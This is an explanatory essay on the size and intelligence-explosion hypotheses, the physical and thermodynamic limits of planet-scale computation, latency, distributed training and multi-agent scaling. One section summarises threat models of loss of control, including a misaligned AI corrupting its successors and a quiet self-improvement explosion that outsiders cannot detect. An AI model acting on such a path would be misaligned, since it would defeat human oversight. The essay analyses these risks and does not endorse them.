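# Would a planet-sized machine be more intelligent, and is the intelligence explosion a well-defined hypothesis?

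## The two claims and who makes them

The size hypothesis is the claim that machines with more computing hardware are more intelligent, and that this holds all the way up to a machine the size of a planet. It generalises what AI companies tell investors and the public when they explain why they build ever larger data centres. The explosion hypothesis is the claim that machines able to design better machines would set off rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. People often confuse the two because both end with a machine far beyond human intelligence, but the size hypothesis doesn't require machines to design better machines.

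### Compute and growth

A modern AI system, or model, is a very long list of numbers and a procedure for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on a large body of data, scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers slightly. Inference is running the finished model. Both consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in FLOP, but companies also use the word for the machinery. In the glossary of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders, it covers processors, networking, storage and power systems.

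Hardware determines how many operations a machine can do per second, and compute is that rate multiplied by time. A machine a million times larger than another does in one second what the smaller one does in about eleven and a half days, provided that the work divides evenly among its parts and the smaller machine has enough memory to hold the problem. This shows only that the larger machine is faster. The size hypothesis is that it would also be more intelligent, and that further claim needs a measure of capability, meaning what a system can do on a stated set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming jobs.

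A quantity grows linearly if each step adds the same amount, and exponentially if each step multiplies it by the same factor, as with compound interest. Logarithmic growth is the inverse of exponential growth, so adding a fixed amount to the output requires multiplying the input by a fixed factor. The table compares a rule where output is proportional to resources with a logarithmic rule where each tenfold increase in resources adds one point.

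| Resources | Output, proportional rule | Output, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 |

### What the companies have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the most precise version of the size hypothesis in "Three Observations", a February 2025 post on his own site. Altman (2025) wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He listed those resources as chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, and added that it appears one can spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".

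The rule can be written as *I* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *R*, where *I* is intelligence, *R* is resources, and *a* and *b* are constants. Multiplying *R* by ten adds exactly *b*, whatever *R* was. The rule has no ceiling, which fits the "without limit" in the size hypothesis, but it does have diminishing returns, because going from one data centre to two brings the same gain as going from a million to two million. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, draws about a gigawatt, and the Sun puts out roughly 4 × 10²⁶ watts, a difference of less than eighteen tenfold steps. If hardware became no more efficient, and data somehow kept pace, a machine running on the whole Sun would be ahead of one running on Abilene by less than 18*b*. Whether that lead is enormous or modest depends on the size of *b* and on what a point of "intelligence" amounts to.

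Data is also an awkward item on Altman's list, because a planet covered in processors would supply compute but not, by itself, more data to learn from.

Altman reconciles diminishing returns with very large spending by claiming, in another of the three observations, that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If value eventually outgrows every exponential of intelligence, and intelligence is the logarithm of resources, then value eventually outgrows every power of resources, including the square and the cube. Each additional dollar would eventually produce more value than the last, even as it bought less intelligence. The case for exponential investment therefore depends at least as much on the claim about value as on the logarithm, and his post offers no measurement to support that claim.

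Altman's best-known remark about planetary scale is much looser. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time". He then wondered about putting them in space instead, perhaps as a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that surrounds a star to collect its light, and said he didn't know. The Daily Grail's *Future Slop* transcribes the passage with scorn. Altman was guessing about demand, saying that the world "needs a lot more processing power". Many data centres answering separate requests would meet that need without any of them being more intelligent than the one in Abilene.

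Elon Musk went further on 2 February 2026, when he announced that SpaceX, his rocket company, had acquired xAI, his AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) describes the announcement as a signed statement on SpaceX's website. Fortune (2026) quotes the mission as now being "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". Sentience is the capacity to feel, which is different from intelligence, and *xAI Blasts Off*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, treats the phrase as presumably fanciful. In the longer extract in SATNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, Musk called space-based AI "obviously the only way to scale", arguing that a millionth of the Sun's energy is over a million times what civilisation now uses. This argument about electricity is a reason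 to put computers in orbit if one wants vastly more of them, but it leaves open how the extra computers would affect the ability of any one system.

Four months later, Musk wrote in a post that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity" (Business Today, 2026). On its face, this is very far from Altman's logarithmic rule, under which a millionfold increase in resources adds six equal steps of intelligence. The two are easier to reconcile if Musk meant the total amount of thinking. Eight billion human brains at about 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, and a millionth of the Sun's output is more than two billion times that. Machines as energy-efficient as brains could therefore do about two billion times as much thinking as humanity does. But this measures the quantity of thinking, and an office of a million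 competent clerks can do a million times the work of one clerk without being a million times cleverer.

SpaceX also made a version of the claim to investors in a legal document, which says that "compute is directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" and with the speed of finishing tasks, for both complex reasoning and agentic work. In agentic work, an AI system carries out a task over many steps. A correlation gives the direction of a relationship but not its shape, so the statement is compatible with Altman's logarithm, Musk's proportionality and a curve that flattens completely somewhere beyond today's machines.

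None of these statements is quite the size hypothesis. The closest widely used idea is the "scaling hypothesis", which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, describes as the idea that adding data and chips would be enough to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across many fields. Marcus judged in February 2025 that pure scaling had failed, but AI systems are now well ahead of the ones he was judging. He also argues that the regularities behind the scaling hypothesis are observations, not laws of physics, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, making the same point. That point does not depend on whether pure scaling has failed. Altman can fairly call the regularities accurate over many orders of magnitude, but a planet-sized machine would be many orders of magnitude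 beyond the range in which they have been observed.

### Good's explosion hypothesis

If investment grows exponentially, as Altman expects, then by his rule intelligence grows only linearly, because the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. It would improve at a steady rate for as long as the money lasts. Acceleration requires a second mechanism, such as the one Good proposed.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

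Ord points out that the argument is implicitly about repetition. A first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its predecessor at building successors. Ord calls this process by its now common name, recursive self-improvement, and includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement is therefore not the same as the explosion, since it could go on for years without any dramatic acceleration. Altman used the phrase in this broad sense in June 2025, when he wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that present tools already help researchers build better AI systems and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

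In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the same minds run faster and faster. He remarks that what it could mean for intelligence to explode is less obvious than it might appear. The same doubt applies to Musk's calculation about the Sun.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Each hypothesis can be true or false whatever the other is, as four cases show.

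- Larger machines are more intelligent all the way up, and intelligent machines speed up the design of better ones. Altman's essay comes close to this picture, with AI research that AI accelerates and "datacenters that can build other datacenters".
- Larger machines are more intelligent all the way up, but better designs become harder to find faster than the designers improve. A planet-sized machine would then be highly intelligent, and it would arrive at the pace of the construction industry.
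- Beyond a certain size more hardware adds nothing, perhaps because signals take too long to cross the machine. AI systems nevertheless keep finding better methods for the hardware they have, and find them faster and faster.
- More hardware gives only more copies of systems like the existing ones, and those systems do little to hasten their own improvement. A planet of processors would be a huge workforce of familiar ability.

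An explosion on fixed hardware is the least intuitive case, and economists have modelled something close to it. In Ord's description of the central step, the amount of AI labour available for research is *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the compute devoted to research and *A* is the efficiency with which AI systems use it. With *C* constant, research raises *A*, which increases the labour available for more research. If new ideas don't become scarce too quickly, *A* accelerates without any added chips. Ord is careful to call this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because it multiplies the amount of work of a given quality.

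However, doubling a machine's efficiency has much the same effect as doubling its size and keeping the old methods. If extra hardware had stopped helping because more calculation of any kind no longer improved performance on the tasks, extra efficiency wouldn't help either, and there would be no explosion of this kind. The size hypothesis could still fail while an explosion happened if the obstacle to size is physical, such as signal delay, and better methods can avoid it, or if new methods achieve things that no amount of the old calculation could.

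So the claims are logically independent, but evidence about one can bear on the other. If more hardware makes AI systems better researchers, every new data centre also strengthens the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI.

### From matter to intelligence

Musk's phrase about a sentient sun connects matter and energy to intelligence but omits the steps between them. First, matter and energy have to become computation, which depends on how many operations the machine can perform per joule and how it sheds heat. The separate computations then have to be coordinated, so that each part receives the results it needs from the others in time to use them. This coordinated computation has to improve performance on tasks, though some tasks may not benefit from it. Finally, better performance has to amount to more intelligence, in a sense of the word that still applies to something the size of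 a planet.

How the whole chain scales depends on every link. Doubling the energy might well double the operations, but if each doubling of operations adds only a fixed amount to performance, then performance grows only logarithmically with energy. If any link stops producing gains at some scale, the links after it stop gaining too.

Current plans for computing in orbit show how easy it is to overlook the second link. SpaceX's *Starmind* page describes satellites that each carry their own computer, exchange data by laser and beam results back to Earth. The company's filing gives inference as the example of the work they would do. A million such satellites could serve a million customers at once, but they would count as one very large machine only if they worked together on a single problem, which is much harder to arrange.

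### The bearing on catastrophic risk

Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote, in a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers have worried mostly about that condition. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins from Good's proposal, and their institute existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

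Ord gives several reasons why the feedback could be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research or society's ability to respond. One AI system with bad aims could corrupt all of its successors. Bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months over a rival could also become decisive.

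Forecasts of a sudden loss of control often rely on one or both of the hypotheses. The explosion hypothesis explains why the loss would be sudden, and the size hypothesis explains how far above human ability the machines could go, if hardware is what gets them there. The difference matters for detecting the danger early. Growth that depends on size needs power stations, chip factories and rocket launches, which outsiders can count, whereas an explosion through better methods could happen inside an existing data centre without any visible change outside.

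## How much computation a planet could supply

Quantum mechanics limits how many operations a kilogram of matter can perform per second. For the whole mass of the Earth, the limit is about 10⁷⁵ operations per second. A real planet-sized machine would fall short by about 45 orders of magnitude, because energy supply and heat removal would limit it long before the amount of matter did.

### The quantum speed limit

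To compute, a machine has to move between clearly distinguishable physical states, and its energy limits how fast it can do so. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy *E*, measured from its lowest possible energy, passes through at most 2*E*/*h* distinguishable states per second in a long sequence. Here *h* is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Adding one joule to a computer therefore adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second. A system that alternates between only two states can go twice as fast, at 4*E*/*h*.

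Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the faster rate to an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". By *E* = *mc*², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the laptop into many small processors wouldn't change the total, since each would have less energy and run proportionally slower. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had reached a similar limit in the 1960s, *mc*²/*h*, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second for each kilogram. Multiplying Bremermann's limit by the Earth's mass, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, gives the 10⁷⁵.

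Memory has its own limit, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π. For the Earth, this also comes to about 10⁷⁵ bits.

Nobody could build the ultimate laptop. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing, and releasing it would turn the laptop into a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The machine would also have to correct its errors and expel them as heat. Lloyd calculates that even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through its one-litre volume, roughly the entire output of the Sun.

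The limit is also less firm than it looks, because it applies to how fast a system passes through distinguishable states, and a computation may not need a new state for every operation. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum system that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states, so its energy doesn't limit its speed. Jordan doubts that the universe permits unlimited speed, and points out that a maximum density of components and a maximum signal speed would restore a limit. For a planet, heat is a much tighter constraint, so this question doesn't affect how much it could compute.

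### The price of erasing a bit

According to a principle due to the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The laws of motion for particles are reversible, so information can't vanish. When a bit is reset to zero, the information about its previous value passes into the random motion of surrounding molecules, as heat.

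Lloyd also considered a less extreme machine made of ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, and estimated that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, one kilogram would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts. Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, according to *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025), so this kilogram would need about 170 times the planet's sunlight.

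Refrigerating the machine doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase information. Cooling lowers the energy needed for each erasure in proportion to the temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as this saves. Quantum computers cooled to 0.015 kelvin are an extreme case, because removing a joule of heat at that temperature takes about 20,000 joules of work. For some problems a quantum computer needs vastly fewer operations, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) goes too far in concluding that quantum computing on Earth is "thermally futile". For ordinary calculation, though, erasure takes less energy overall only if the surroundings are already cold.

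### What the Earth's sunlight would buy

Dividing 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit gives about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second. Real chips are far less efficient. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and a server containing eight of them draws about 10 kilowatts, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP. Running on all of the Earth's sunlight, such servers would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per second, or a fifth of that with solar panels that convert 20 per cent of the light into electricity.

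*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. If that pace has held since 2022, the best chips of late 2026 are nearly three times as efficient as the H100, and the planet's total rises to about 4 × 10²⁹.

In the same paper, Ho and colleagues estimate how efficient the present technology can become. A transistor needs ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping it, and even a 16-bit multiplier might take about 4,800 transistors. Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. By the paper's figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending a single bit across a chip takes 0.6, and sending it to another chip takes between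 1 and 10. Allowing for switching, wiring and leakage, they put the ceiling at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about two hundred times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aim only for the right order of magnitude, and a different kind of hardware could exceed this ceiling.

| Machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Mass of the Earth at Bremermann's limit | 8 × 10⁷⁴ |
| Earth's sunlight at Landauer's limit, room temperature | 6 × 10³⁷ bit erasures |
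| Earth's sunlight at the ceiling of Ho and colleagues | 8 × 10³² four-bit operations |
| Earth's sunlight with H100 servers | 1.3 × 10²⁹ 16-bit FLOP |
| One gigawatt with H100 servers | 8 × 10²⁰ 16-bit FLOP |

Lloyd and Reilly estimate that all the world's digital computers together perform between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations per second, by multiplying 10 to 100 billion processors by 10 to 100 billion operations per second each. The lower end is too low for 2026, since a single one-gigawatt site full of H100s would perform eight times as many. Comparing power is easier than counting processors. If the world's AI data centres drew a total of 30 gigawatts, a machine using the same chips and running on all the sunlight Earth receives would have nearly six million times their compute.

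The planet has 170 million times the power of the gigawatt site at Abilene, or a little over eight tenfold increases. A two-hundredfold gain in chip efficiency would add only 2.3 more. If Altman's logarithmic rule held that far, covering the planet would raise intelligence about eight times as much as going from one Abilene to ten.

Fusion reactors could give a planet more power than sunlight does, but all of it would end up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) places the "Kelvin limit" at the point where this heat would raise the surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water. Today's processors also run no hotter than about that temperature. Ignoring the atmosphere, a body of the Earth's size at 373 kelvin radiates about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, only 3.3 times the sunlight it intercepts. Even unlimited fusion would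 therefore little more than triple the planet's computation, unless the chips could run much hotter or became more efficient.

### Why size favours thin shells

A solid machine can shed less heat per kilogram as it grows. Doubling its radius gives it eight times the mass but only four times the surface, so the power it can sustain per kilogram halves. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, concludes that in a large enough conventional computer only the outermost layer can do useful work. The interior could hold memory if it gave off almost no heat.

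On an Earth-sized machine, heat would limit computing to a thin layer. At 373 kelvin, the planet could shed about a ten-millionth of a watt per kilogram of its mass, whereas an H100 server gives off 77 watts per kilogram. A layer of servers 1.6 centimetres thick, packed side by side over land and sea, would produce all the heat the planet could shed. Nearly all of the planet's mass would be useless for computing, so the term "planet-sized" describes a machine's area but gives very little indication of how much of its material is at work.

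Taking the planet apart would put far more of it to use. Wright (2023) notes in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that an Earth's mass of material could form a shell one centimetre thick around the Sun at the Earth's distance. The shell would intercept the Sun's entire output, more than two billion times what reaches the Earth, and every part of it could collect sunlight and radiate heat into space. A rigid shell would be unstable, so Wright assumes a swarm of satellites, each with a collector facing the Sun and a radiator facing away.

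Robert Bradbury's matrioshka brain, an idea from the 1990s named after Russian nesting dolls, places several such shells one inside another. The innermost shell is hot and runs on starlight, the next runs on its waste heat, and so on outwards to shells not much warmer than interstellar space. Wright shows that the inner shells add no computing capacity if the computer works at Landauer's limit. The number of erasures depends on how much entropy, roughly disorder, the structure can add to the light before releasing it. That depends only on the temperatures of the star and the outermost shell, so any erasure an inner shell performs leaves one fewer for the outer shell.

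Nesting shells helps more when computers operate far above Landauer's limit, as today's do. The number of operations then depends mainly on how much work the machine can extract, and heat from one shell can power another at a lower temperature. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could extract about 3.6 times the star's output in useful work, and infinitely many between the same temperatures about 5.4 times. However, a 10-kelvin shell around the Sun would have to be about 1,500 times as far out as the Earth, and a shell that size one centimetre thick would have several times the Sun's mass.

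Even for a single shell, doubling the mass adds only about 20 per cent to the rate of computation. A larger shell is colder, so each erasure at Landauer's limit takes less energy, but the temperature falls only with the square root of the radius. Wright concludes that the best use of limited material is a small, hot swarm close to the star, which is nearly the opposite of Bradbury's picture.

### Computing without erasing

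Under Landauer's principle, erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, but computation as such need not. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate avoids this loss. It passes the first two of its three inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so the outputs determine the inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this are enough for any computation.

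Reversible computers still produce some heat. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) proves this for any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, and correcting errors also produces heat because it discards information. In the best designs, however, the heat per operation is proportional to speed, so a machine with four times as many parts, each running at half speed, does twice as much computing for the same total heat. By Earley's scaling laws, doubling the radius of a solid machine raises its maximum rate of computation fourfold if it is conventional and about 5.7-fold if it is reversible.

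Reversible parts could provide a large gain at the scale of the Earth. Suppose that at full speed they gave off as much heat per unit of volume as H100 servers. Filling the entire planet with them, instead of only the outer 1.6 centimetres, would provide about 130 million times as many parts and allow some 11,000 times as much computation. Each part would then run at about one eleven-thousandth of its full speed, so the machine would suit only work that can be split into an enormous number of pieces and done simultaneously. This assumption about reversible parts is very optimistic. Engineers have built reversible circuits that save energy, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their forecast because chips would need substantial redesign.

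### Roberts's black holes

Gravity limits a machine's size even if heat does not. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, Roberts imagines adding servers of constant density to a single pile. The pile's mass grows in proportion to the number of servers, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number. The radius within which a given mass becomes a black hole grows in proportion to the mass, so it eventually exceeds the radius of the pile. For H100 servers, Roberts estimates that this happens at roughly 10³⁷ GPUs.

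He takes this to show that there is "no such thing as unbounded computation", and that a cycle of machines designing better machines must eventually end. He is right that there are limits, and black holes aren't the only reason for them. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argue that the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves any civilisation only a finite amount of energy to collect, enough to process about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in its future. They calculate that computing power could not keep growing at its historical exponential rate for more than about 600 years.

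However, 10³⁷ GPUs in their servers would weigh as much as 80 million Suns. A planet covered in enough H100 servers to use all its sunlight would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ of them, so the black-hole limit doesn't constrain a planet-sized machine. It also doesn't constrain a machine whose parts are spread more thinly, though signals would take longer to cross it. Nor does it limit how much each chip could achieve with better methods. Roberts hopes that physical limits will rule out the most extreme scenarios of AI risk, but his argument excludes only those that need literally unlimited computation. He concedes that the argument probably makes no practical difference to anyone who thinks of AI as a technology, even an extraordinarily transformative one.

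## Whether a planet-sized machine could work as one

H100 servers powered by all the sunlight that reaches Earth would perform about 10²⁹ operations per second, but that total doesn't determine how quickly they could finish a single task. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, one chip may as well do them all, because adding more chips won't speed it up. Latency, the delay before a signal from one part of a machine reaches another, largely determines whether the planet's chips would amount to one very capable thinker or millions of ordinary ones.

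### Signals across a planet

Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter, long enough for a chip running at two billion cycles per second to complete about 85 million cycles. The real delay would be longer, because the computing layer would lie on the surface and signals would have to go around the planet. Going halfway round takes about 67 milliseconds in a vacuum and 100 through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. Across Jupiter, even the straight-line delay is almost half a second. Anders Sandberg analysed a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a giant planet, in a 1999 paper.

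Suppose a neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, has 100 layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. If the designers spread it so widely that every layer has to wait for one signal from the far side of the Earth, a single pass through the network takes 4.3 seconds. A language model needs one pass for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take over an hour, however many chips the machine had.

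A sensible designer would keep each copy of the network in one place and give the copies separate work. How much faster this makes the whole job depends on how much of the work is separable. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from *s* processors as

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. If one per cent of the work is serial, meaning that it has to happen in sequence, the speed-up can never exceed 100. The last row of the table has one processor for each of the 170 million gigawatt sites that the Earth's sunlight could power.

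| Processors | Speed-up, 1% serial | Speed-up, 0.01% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 909 |
| 170 million | 100 | 10,000 |

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law also applies to teams of AI agents. They gave teams of one to five agents twenty small programming jobs and varied how many of the jobs depended on earlier ones. For five agents, the law allows a speed-up of at most 3.6 if 90 per cent of the work can be done in parallel, and 1.2 if 20 per cent can. As the law predicts, teams gained more speed when more of the work was parallel. But on the most parallel work the typical speed-up was about 2.2, significantly below the limit, even though the researchers had divided up the jobs in advance. The shortfall came mainly from two of the three models tested.

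Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. People with larger machines usually take on larger jobs, as AI companies do when they train larger models, and the serial part may be a smaller share of a larger job.

### One training run on many chips

Training adjusts a model's numbers in steps, and each step uses one batch of text. The chips calculate how each number should change, average the results over the batch and update the numbers. The next step starts from the updated numbers, so it can't begin until the current step finishes. Within a step, many chips can split the batch between them, and a larger batch can use more chips.

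Beyond a point called the critical batch size, enlarging the batch helps little. A batch provides only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the numbers, and once the estimate is good, more text hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, use a conjectured formula in which a step with batch size *b* reduces the error by Δ/(1 + *B*/*b*), where Δ is the reduction from an infinitely large batch and *B* is the critical batch size. A batch of size *B* achieves half of the possible reduction. One ten times larger achieves 91 per cent, so using more computers to enlarge the batch further could add at most the remaining nine per cent.

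Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical batch size to grow as models improve, but only with the sixth root of the training compute. Under the standard recipe, a millionfold increase in compute trains a model with a thousand times as many parameters on a thousand times as much text. The batch grows tenfold, so training takes a hundred times as many steps. If the model follows the pattern of earlier ones, it also has about 6.5 times as many layers, so the chain of operations that must run one after another is about 650 times as long. This chain grows more slowly than the total work, but if compute keeps growing and the deadline is fixed, it eventually takes up all the time available.

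Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the size of the largest possible training run. They estimate that each sequential operation takes at least nine microseconds, including communication between chips. With 100 blocks of layers, batches of four million tokens and three months to finish, the limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips a company owns. On H100s, moving data between and within chips would already start to slow the arithmetic at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time of the study.

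In three months, the Earth's sunlight could power about 10³⁶ FLOP on H100 servers, some 50,000 times what the limit allows for a single run. That limit assumes a delay of nine microseconds, which applies to chips inside one data centre. If every operation in the chain had to wait 43 milliseconds for a signal to cross the planet, the same formula gives a largest run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the largest in 2024. The planet's chips could do that much arithmetic in eight microseconds and would be idle for the rest of the three months.

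These estimates are rough because the limit depends on the square of both the batch size and the delay. Other researchers have found that critical batch sizes grow with about the cube root of compute. In the most optimistic case that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider, the limit for a machine with nine-microsecond delays rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, more than the planet could supply in three months. How fast critical batch sizes can grow therefore matters at least as much as the speed of light, and it depends on how learning works, so better cables can't change it.

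### Training across distant sites

Companies already want to train single models across several data centres, and they can avoid most of the waiting for data to travel between them. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method from 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for a set number of steps. The sites then exchange the total change in each parameter, average these changes and continue training from the result. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each copy ideally runs on closely connected chips, so only the occasional exchange has to cross a slow link. If the sites exchange changes once every 50 steps, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters.

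The amount of data is a bigger problem, since every exchange involves the whole model. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that staggers the exchanges and compresses each change to four bits. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that exchange updates over long fibre links. At 1,000 kilometres, one wavelength of laser light could carry about 52 billion changes per second at the usual 16 bits each, or 158 billion at five bits. For a model with a trillion parameters, one exchange over one wavelength would take 19 seconds at 16 bits and 6 seconds at five bits.

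In Reddy's small test problem, compressing the changes to five bits raised the final error by 0.4 per cent, compressing them to four bits raised it by 1.8 per cent, and losing one round in ten raised it by 2.4 per cent. Random transmission errors caused a more serious problem by giving each site a slightly different update, so that the copies drifted apart. The penalty grew from 0.8 per cent after 40 rounds to almost 29 per cent after 640, but an exact resynchronisation every ten rounds kept it below one per cent. The test model had only 22,000 numbers, though Reddy also briefly trained a language model with 70 million from scratch and fine-tuned others with up to a billion. The results show which errors a distributed run has to guard against, but the penalties may be quite different for a model thousands of times larger.

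Methods like DiLoCo greatly weaken the latency objection, at least for a handful of sites, but they don't give 170 million sites useful work. A batch of four million tokens is too small to give each site one token. If batch size grew with the sixth root of compute, a run ten billion times larger than the biggest of 2024 would have about one token per site per batch. With the cube root, it would have about fifty. A gigawatt data centre that processed fifty tokens and then waited for the other sites would be idle almost all the time. It would be better to train many different models, or to train one on far fewer sites and use the rest to run it.

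### A population of agents

Running a finished model is much easier to spread out, because the copies needn't exchange anything. The planet could host a vast number of AI agents, each working at full speed in its own data centre. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that adding agents helps much more with speed than with intelligence, by which he means solving harder problems. He takes the gains measured with around a hundred parallel agents and extends the curves to a billion, where they fall orders of magnitude below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. Extending a curve that far is risky, and Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like.

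One of the most detailed experiments supports him on agents that work alone. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of twelve tasks, including speeding up chip software, formalising a mathematical proof and finding a way to attack a browser. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Twenty agents achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the improvement that a hundred achieved, and fifty achieved 81 to 100 per cent.

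Simple statistics explain the pattern. If the agents' scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* scores is on average about *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*). The square root is about 3.0 for a hundred agents, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. Going from a hundred agents to a billion therefore only slightly more than doubles the gain over an average agent. Real scores often don't follow a bell curve, and the formula predicted the outcome imperfectly. Many of the tasks also had a maximum score, which makes any method level off eventually. If a problem has no partial credit and one agent in a million solves it, a hundred agents would almost certainly fail, but ten million would almost certainly include one that succeeds.

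Identical agents also tend to make the same mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two different agents based on large language models (LLMs) did as well as or better than sixteen identical ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. For some teams that number has a fixed limit, while for others it keeps rising as members are added. A planet full of copies of one model would be more prone to shared mistakes than a planet with many different models.

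Letting agents talk to each other can improve or worsen their performance. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents, peaked and then fell, while token use grew with the square of team size. On logical reasoning, one model's accuracy dropped by 27 per cent when the team grew from one agent to eight. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test of groups of 4 to 128 agents on one artificial task, where performance peaked at 16 agents. The best size depends on the task. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams brought large gains on work that divides easily and losses on work that must be done in sequence, much as Amdahl's law would suggest.

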